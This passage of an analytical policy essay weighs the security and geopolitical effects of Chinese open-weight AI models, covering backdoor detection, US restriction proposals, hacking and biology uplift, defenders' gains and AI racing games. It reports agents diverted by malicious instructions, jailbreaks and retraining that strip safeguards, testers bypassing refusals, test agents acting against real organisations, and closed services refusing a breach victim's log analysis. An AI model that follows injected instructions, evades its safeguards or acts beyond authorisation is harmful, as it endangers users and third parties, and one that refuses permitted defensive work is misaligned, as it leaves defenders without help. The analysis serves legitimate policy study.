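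The largest model in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner also works best when the cue and the response are fixed. It may miss a backdoor that depends on context, especially if the developer has trained the model to ignore cues that resemble the real one. Other researchers have succeeded at a simpler task, detecting from a model's internal activity that it is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, their detectors almost always ranked misbehaving cases as more suspicious than normal ones. But the researchers built the test models themselves, and a hostile government might hide a backdoor more carefully.

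A company can protect itself without finding the backdoor. A model cannot send data unless the software around it has a network connection and lets the model use it. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces or proposes to do as untrusted, and that it checks the model's files against a digital fingerprint. The fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered the model since publication, but it doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor. Restricting what the model may do helps in both cases.

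Planting a backdoor in published weights would also be risky. Researchers anywhere can study the file for years, and a single confirmed discovery could drive away many foreign users of Chinese models. A government might accept that risk for a chance to disable a rival's systems in wartime. That possibility is serious enough to justify keeping Chinese models out of systems whose failure would be disastrous, but it gives Airbnb little reason to avoid them for customer service.

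The evidence for ordinary security flaws is stronger than the evidence for deliberate backdoors. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. An attacker from any country could exploit this weakness without a backdoor or help from Beijing.

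### The quarrel over restriction

After Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered several ways to restrict Chinese models, including trade blacklisting and an order making American companies liable for hosting them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also lists milder options, such as disclosure requirements and a ban limited to government systems.

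Industry answered on 27 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open weights lower prices through competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. The letter had 179 signatories at first, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* identifies Anthropic as the only leading North American laboratory that didn't sign. Nvidia has as much commercial interest here as Anthropic does, because it sells the chips that run open models.

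CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours neither a ban nor inaction, pointed out in August that the letter does not mention China. The letter therefore avoids the hardest question, which is whether to restrict Chinese models in particular. Washington could ban those and leave American open models alone, which would preserve some of the competition the signatories value. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) has a similar limitation. It argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. This is a strong argument against restricting open weights in general, but a weaker one against restricting only Chinese models. The best argument against that narrower rule is that businesses would lose cheap models that work before they had equally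 good American replacements.

In his letter, Khanna asked for evidence and did not take a side on a ban. He wanted to know whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and how the government would measure the risks while CAISI had no permanent director.

By November the government had excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The chairmen want to exclude all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. Two more of their 12 recommendations address hidden use. A provenance standard would record where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside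 a product. Either could have revealed which model Composer 2 was built on.

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter for Lawfare, calls the chairmen's account of specific dangers "a bit handwavy". They warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is probably true of any AI system. His criticism is fair when it comes to backdoors, because the public evidence for them consists of demonstrations by researchers. Some of the missing detail may be in the report's classified annex. But a hostile government has a motive that a careless developer lacks, so it is reasonable to consider where a model comes from when deciding how much to test it.

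As a remedy, Uren and the chairmen both want the United States to support its own open models with public computing power and government customers. The chairmen would also give American developers of open models lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against that, since it would legalize a practice they accuse Chinese companies of.

Political pressure has had an effect even without a ban. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

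### Dependence on a closed service

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a state can exploit a network that others rely on, either by watching what passes through its central points or by cutting opponents off from them. A closed AI service gives the developer's government both powers, while a model that runs on the user's own machines gives it neither. On surveillance, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server.

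Washington's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 lasted only until 1 July, but it showed foreign governments that an American service could disappear overnight. Beijing can't cut off a copy of Qwen in Jakarta that way, but it could cut off foreigners who use Alibaba's or Moonshot's own services, as many do because the largest models need so much hardware.

This complicates the comparison with Huawei. A third country that chooses a Chinese open model over a closed American one may become less vulnerable to sudden coercion, but it takes on the risk of hidden behaviour in the model and slower pressure later. Sharma says American companies are offering these countries the dependence they want to avoid. She recommends that the United States offer good open models along with affordable computing power and finance.

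### Restraint or weapon

American businesses now use Chinese models, while Chinese laboratories need American chips and learn from the outputs of American models. In principle this could restrain both governments, because each would hurt its own companies by cutting off the other's technology. The industry letter is some evidence for that. Hundreds of American companies and organisations had a reason to oppose restrictions, and over the following months Washington limited its bans to government systems.

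But dependence restrains a government only if the loss would be large and a replacement hard to find. American companies could move most of their work from Chinese models to others within months, so fear of losing the models gives Washington little reason to hold back in other disputes with China. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, which gave Washington leverage over China. It restricted Chinese companies' remote access to the chips in November 2026, even though American companies were still building on Qwen and Kimi.

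Cutting off a rival's access can also become less effective with use. Just Security argues that the spread of Chinese models despite export controls has shown the limits of trying to deny China technology. Each cut-off also gives its target a reason to find another supplier. Moonshot is looking for other sources of computing power, and the chairmen want American substitutes for Moonshot's models.

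Near parity makes substitutes easier to find. If several open models from different countries are about equally good, a government gains little by withholding one of them, and a buyer cut off from Claude can fall back on a model a few months older. A wider gap would give the leading state more power to coerce buyers, who would have fewer alternatives. Parity does not protect buyers against hidden behaviour, because the better Chinese models become, the more companies will trust them with important work.

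## Dangerous capabilities outside the two governments' control

A ransomware gang or a small hostile state can download the same model that Airbnb uses for customer service. Even if Washington and Beijing both restrained their own hackers, someone neither government controls could still attack them. But hospitals and ministries can also download the model to defend themselves. Whether publishing a model does more harm than good depends largely on who could have obtained a comparable one anyway.

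### What attackers gain

Open models can make hacking cheaper. In July 2026 AISI estimated the cost of running a model for 100 million tokens while it attacked a simulated network. The cost was roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed, and $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are open. Using that many tokens on each of 10,000 targets would cost about $850,000 with Opus and $11,900 with V4 Pro.

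V4 Pro was also worse at hacking. It got less far through the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI also compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices and leave out the attackers' wages and the work of reaching a target. Saving $39 on a run would matter little to a gang that already employs skilled hackers, but it might matter to someone attacking thousands of small businesses.

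Freedom from supervision probably matters more than price. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got round the refusals by asking again. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

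Closed models are vulnerable too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in models from xAI and Google. These are ways of wording a request that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. The companies can patch these vulnerabilities and close the accounts of people who exploit them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open models that people have already retrained to disable their safeguards. They think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the process tedious.

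Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities. In another test, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

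### Turning repairs into attacks

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Finding the flaw this way used to take a specialist days or weeks, which gave most users time to update.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 per release. The researchers told the model which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the public code changes made since. It succeeded against all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The finished attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a particular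 web page.

Besides the published repairs, each attack needed a way out of the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment where it handles web pages. The model found and used an undisclosed flaw to get out. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, so a new attack would need a different one. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Still, ordinary criminals can afford an attack on a major browser that costs $1,000.

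Closed models could already do this kind of work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's security team concluded in a study that one person could turn a month's worth of software fixes into working attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The release of GLM-5.3 gave this ability to people whose accounts Anthropic or OpenAI would have closed.

Attackers seem interested in open models. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily its safeguards could be overcome, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The security firm Dream watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw and aim it at government customers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Dream also found that somebody had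 used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers may not have used an open-weight model, because open-source agent software can also run on a closed one. Nobody has measured how many attacks happened only because a strong model was free to download, so it is hard to say how much harm publishing such models has done so far.

### Biology

Hacking takes little more than a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. AI can replace some of that skill. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help,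 and that models were significantly more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with trained biologists on several steps of assembling a virus's DNA. The best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but did so less consistently on those that required creativity. The experiments tested the steps separately, whereas a terrorist group would have to complete all of them without getting caught, and failure at any one could stop it.

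Open models seem to be about as close to the frontier in biology as in hacking, although testers have published less about biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated human expert score. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models on biology in 2026.

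Small states, as well as terrorists, may benefit from open models. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A government with trained scientists and its own laboratories can use advice that would be useless to an amateur, and it can get that advice privately from an open model.

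Developers of open models have one promising defence against biological misuse, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance (2025)* found that models trained this way kept their general abilities and still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens. One version took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so this is not a serious obstacle.

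The results of filtering vary, though. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and think filtering is better at removing a whole field of science than a narrow topic. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering worked well on open protein models but that its effects might not survive retraining. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an attacker could also get around filtering by using a general coding agent to modify a biological model or build a new one. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that knows nothing about attacks cannot help defenders find flaws.

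### What defenders gain

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders is still Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion. The agents got in through a malicious dataset and spread across the company's systems over a weekend. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, so the security team tried to analyse it with leading closed models. The services refused these requests because their guardrails could not distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's.

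The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this let the team reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Because the team didn't send the log to an outside service, the passwords and other credentials in it never left the company.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency, but it does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on closed services. Commey adds that nobody repeated the analysis with other models, so GLM-5.2's contribution is unknown. He suggests that a company could offer emergency access to responders whose identity it has checked, or supply critical organisations with a private copy of a model, either of which would have helped without giving attackers anything. The incident is strong evidence that defenders need capable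 models with fewer restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them.

Models also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which it rates as high or critical severity, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Closed models have probably contributed more so far. Epoch AI (2026) reports that leading organisations disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the previous monthly record, after Anthropic and OpenAI began using their strongest models to find flaws in important software.

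Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The security experts in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) mostly support Papadatos for now. They expect two or three years in which automation mostly benefits attackers. In the long run, they expect defenders to win because AI will repair existing software and write new software without flaws.

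### Whom withholding delays

If a laboratory keeps a dangerous model to itself, everyone who wanted it has to find an alternative, and some will do so faster than others. Commey models the effects of this difference in speed.

He considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Defenders are spread across many organisations, most of them short of money and unwilling to break the law. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model if it were free and easy to get, but would not go to much trouble for it.

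Under restriction, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute, meaning another model good enough for the task. Commey assumes that a group still waiting has the same chance of finding one each month. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. An agency with a rate of 0.50 from theft and 0.45 from foreign releases would have a total rate of 0.95.

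The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model raises that chance to 1 immediately. If the model gives a group capability q, publication therefore raises the group's expected capability at time t by q·e^(−λt) compared with restriction. Commey's illustrative rates give the following results for q = 1 and t = 1 year.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute after one year | Capability that publication adds |
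|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | near 0 | near 1 |

Defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do, because more of those adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. By the same reasoning, Commey's calculation gives adversaries more access than defenders under restriction if and only if they find substitutes at a higher rate. He measures access as the time each group has a substitute, giving less weight to later years. At his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90.

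That alone does not justify publication. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, and there may be many of them. Whether adversaries or defenders gain more depends on the rate at which each finds substitutes and on how useful the model is to each. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, publication would add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. If a model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries could gain more even if they found substitutes faster than defenders.

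Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured these rates. Assuming a constant chance is also a simplification, because a single new release can give everyone a substitute on the same day.

### A state that already has a substitute

The closer a rival state's own laboratories are to matching a new American model, the less an American company can deny the rival by keeping that model closed. If the rival needs two years on average to obtain something as good, its rate in these calculations is 0.5 per year, and publication would add 0.61 to its expected capability after a year. If it needs only six months on average, its rate is 2 per year, and publication would add 0.14.

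In the limiting case where the rival already has an adequate substitute, keeping the model closed makes no difference to the rival but still denies the model to domestic defenders and opportunistic attackers. Commey shows that publishing with safeguards is then better if its yearly benefits, minus the yearly harm from added misuse, exceed the discount rate multiplied by the one-off loss from giving up control of the weights.

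For example, suppose publishing a model prevents 0.30 of harm a year by helping defenders, causes 0.20 of harm a year through misuse, has no other benefits and brings a one-off loss of 0.38. The net benefit is 0.10 a year. At a discount rate of 0.35, the one-off loss is equivalent to 0.133 a year, so the model should stay closed. If misuse caused only 0.15 of harm a year, the net benefit would be 0.15 and publication would be better. The decision depends entirely on third parties, because the rival has the same capability whether or not the model is published.

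A state can have a substitute for one task but not for another. Kimi K3 may have been good enough for sorting stolen documents in July 2026, but it could not replace the best American models for attacking browsers. The argument also does not apply to an unreleased model far ahead of anything the rival has. Publishing such a model would greatly improve the rival's capabilities, and few people propose it.

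### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did something like this when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. Anthropic's partners got a similar head start with Mythos Preview, until GLM-5.3 ended their advantage on many tasks.

The head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ and the model becomes public after τ years, Commey gives the chance that defenders deploy in time as μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

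With his adversary rate of 0.95 and a head start of six months, defenders who take five months on average to deploy repairs succeed about 60% of the time, and those who take two years succeed about 18% of the time. Waiting longer to publish would not make up for such slow repairs. Even if the model never became public, the slower defenders would succeed only about a third of the time, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first.

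Commey also compared four policies by their total benefits and harms. He varied 13 inputs together, including the rates, the amount of misuse and the benefits of access, and calculated which policy was best for each of 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

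The 43.6% is the share of input combinations that favored publication with safeguards, not the probability that it is the right policy. Commey chose the range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across it, with no evidence that each combination was equally likely. The shares also depend on how wide he made the ranges. The share for keeping the model closed rose from 18.3% to 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with publication with safeguards at 33.4%, and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

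Commey's comparison is more useful for showing how the choice depends on the assumed level of opportunistic misuse. Keeping the AI model closed was best in 2.5% of cases when he set that level low, and in 38.2% when he set it high. In his analysis, safeguards are valuable even though experts can remove them, because they still deter some casual attackers. That value will shrink if people share versions with the safeguards already removed, and Casper and colleagues show that people do this.

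### When open models might match the December result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a result that makes the length of the defenders' head start matter more. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberate way in, and expected it to hold out against every model released that year. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that ran to completion.

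The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons. But the models had no passwords and nobody helped them. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

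As a rough extrapolation, if open models trail by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between April and July 2027, counting from the publication of the result. But GPT-6 Astra is older than the result. AISI had published a different evaluation of it on 28 September, and counting from then gives late January to late April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used a lag of four to six months and said that open models would likely have comparable abilities during 2027.

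The date could easily be later. Open models may not keep up with a jump this large, since the Astra models invented techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The new American limits on renting chips may delay the next Chinese models, and Beijing's draft export rules could keep the most capable hacking models private. On the other hand, a determined attacker might get more out of an open model than AISI's testers do.

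If an open model used as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost as much per token as GLM-5.2, the median attack would cost about $34. The cost of an attack would then protect very few targets. Attackers would still have to gain initial access to a network and avoid detection. Haigh thinks the newest models may already be able to compromise some British company networks by themselves. He advises organisations to install security patches within hours, disconnect from the internet any systems they cannot monitor, and treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

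### The dispute over cryptography research

In the same week, the American government disagreed in public with two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, about whether to withhold a line of research rather than a single model. The companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical methods that protect information online, and had reported them to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the companies to pause such research.

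HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the NSA wanted the research confined to small teams that would coordinate with it. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, which draws on Axios reporting, adds that the request also went to Google and that it was unclear which companies had complied. British and American officials agree that there is no immediate danger, but Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC confirmed that one discovery was "new" and "valid".

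On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI replied that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). This is the argument in Commey's model applied to knowledge. If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, they may find the same weaknesses in about six months. A hint about where to look could help them do so much sooner, so the companies have good reason to keep the details secret even if they continue the research.

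Unlike keeping existing results secret, pausing research would certainly delay Americans in learning which systems they need to replace. It would delay rivals only if they depended on American discoveries. A short pause could still be worthwhile if the government needed time to contain a leak or set up secure procedures. Both companies want to continue their research, so they are not disinterested judges of whether to pause.

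Replacing the vulnerable methods is a large job that has already begun. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Britain and the United States aim to finish by the start of 2031, and that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect these newer methods. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

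Keeping a codebreaking method secret cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied if the rival later discovers the method independently. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they have the means. New encryption will protect only messages sent after a system adopts it, so defenders have a reason to adopt it quickly even if everyone keeps the method secret.

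Foreign governments may also doubt the NSA's motives. An agency that breaks codes could use a new weakness before others repair it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it wants secrecy to protect the public or to read foreign messages, so Beijing could reasonably prepare for both. Near parity between published models does not reduce this doubt, because the discovery came from research that neither company has published in full.

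### Attacks blamed on the wrong state

A third party's attack endangers relations between states when the victim blames a rival government. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible or which model the attackers had used. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, five days without that explanation could have been long enough for China to blame the US government.

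OpenAI could explain the attack because it had run the model itself. A company that sells access to a closed model also has accounts and records that may help investigators find a culprit. If a gang runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no company has such records. Traces of a Chinese model would reveal very little about the attacker's nationality, since anyone can download GLM or Qwen. A frightened government might still treat those traces as evidence against Beijing.

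Wider access also makes it less reliable to assume that a rival state is behind a sophisticated attack. Suppose a country suffers ten such attacks a year, nine by a rival state and one by somebody else. If it blames the rival every time, it will be right nine times out of ten. If open models then let others carry out nine attacks a year while the rival still carries out nine, blaming the rival will be right only half the time.

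Uncertainty about who carried out an attack could make governments more cautious, and so less likely to retaliate against the wrong state. But a rival could exploit that caution by hiding its own attacks among those of criminals. A victim that demands less proof before responding gives the rival more reason to hold back, but it will sometimes punish an innocent state. Better models do not remove this problem, although they can speed up the investigation, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

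A government body may also cause an attack without intending to. In 2026 AISI, part of the British government, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A foreign victim that traced the activity to AISI could easily have mistaken a test that had gone wrong for an operation by British intelligence.

Washington and Beijing would both lose from a war over a third party's attack, and both would suffer if a terrorist group released a dangerous virus. This gives them a reason to warn each other about accidents, exchange technical evidence after an attack and help third countries repair shared software, even without a treaty on releasing models. Like the bars on a window in Jervis's example, repairs make one country safer without threatening another. But an intelligence agency that uses a software flaw for spying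 gives up an advantage when it discloses the flaw, so the two governments will not share everything.

Neither government has yet made third-party misuse of open models its main concern. The Next Web reports that the voluntary American framework for reviewing frontier models did not cover open ones, at least at first. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford as saying that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Beijing's draft export controls on hacking models would go further, but anyone who already has GLM-5.3 would still have it.

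## How a narrow gap affects the incentive to race

A laboratory can accidentally cause a disaster by building a powerful AI before learning how to control it. The damage could reach both the United States and China, so both would gain if their laboratories took their time. But each also fears that the other will build powerful AI first. Amodei describes this problem informally when he claims that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead.

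Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied how a narrow gap affects the incentive to race using games, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of a contest. Each player chooses the best reply to what the others do, and the analyst looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. In most of these games, the leader gives up more by being cautious when a rival is close. But in one, the danger is greatest when a bitter rival is a short distance behind, and in another, the two sides start to hold back together only once they are level.

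### Why a short lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the basic game, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

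A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the follower trails the leader by a gap Δ. To win, the follower has to undercut the leader's safety level, s, by more than Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting is not worthwhile when s is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

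With e = 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%.

If full precautions would delay a project by ten months, a gap of 0.4 is a four-month lead and a gap of 0.1 is a one-month lead. A leader with a four-month lead spends five months on precautions, one more than its lead, because the follower could win only by taking almost no precautions and would rather lose than run that risk. Amodei's rule that the leader can slow down only by its lead holds exactly in this game when e = 1.

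The length of the lead therefore matters only relative to the time that precautions take. With e = 0.8, a six-month lead is enough for full safety if full precautions take seven and a half months or less. If they take two years, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.31. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a much more powerful AI safe, so the present gap could be ample or far too short.

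The game probably overstates the harm from a short lead. It assumes that each month of precautions is equally useful, but the first weeks of testing may well catch the worst faults. It also assumes that all players know the odds of disaster and care about them equally.

### Knowing where the rival stands

Publishing an AI model also reveals how capable its maker is, since anyone can test the model. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can add to the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1, whose capabilities span a range four times the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

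| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins because all the others would have to be weak too. When teams can see each other's capabilities, even a strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, as it usually is with five teams.

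This result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its game, two states race for a military technology, and a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30.

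When states know each other's capability, they compete harder if they are close and less if they are far apart. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, the drop in competition between states that are far apart outweighs the increase between those that are close.

The incentive to race depends largely on whether a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. Anthropic's view that AI will speed up its own development implies that a small lead could be. Ding's history of how slowly militaries adopt technology implies the opposite. If he is right, it may be safer for Washington and Beijing to see each other's progress than to guess at it.

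Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this. Its air force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the country built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, yet by 1965 it had more than a thousand. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival. President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project. It failed in a test that December, and the United States reached orbit early in 1958.

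A downloadable model is more like Sputnik than Khrushchev's boast about Soviet missiles, because outsiders can verify what it does. But the United States sped up its own programs in both cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether openness or secrecy does more to encourage racing.

The same game becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example because both states run risky tests during the race. Each state's precautions then slow only that state but protect both, so each takes fewer of them. AI fits this version better than the one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Moonshot and OpenAI each train and run their own models, and either could have an accident.

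### The follower that is almost level

The danger peaks when the rivals are equal in these games, but not always in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). States in that model can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they know how to use it more safely. A wide gap is safer than a narrow one if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is weak, because the follower then waits unless it catches up.

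If the rivals are bitter enemies, a fairly capable follower that is slightly behind is willing to cut corners on safety, because it may have no chance of winning otherwise. If it catches up, it has a reasonable chance of winning without doing so, and the shared risk falls.

This matters for American policy, because China is a capable follower and American chip controls are designed to keep it behind. If Beijing thought an American victory would be intolerable, keeping Chinese laboratories six months behind could be particularly dangerous. They might stop taking dangerous risks if the American lead were much longer, or if the two sides were at parity. If Beijing's hostility is more moderate, a longer lead is safer. Stafford and colleagues cannot settle which description fits, since that depends on how Chinese leaders see the stakes.

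### When a state would rather pause

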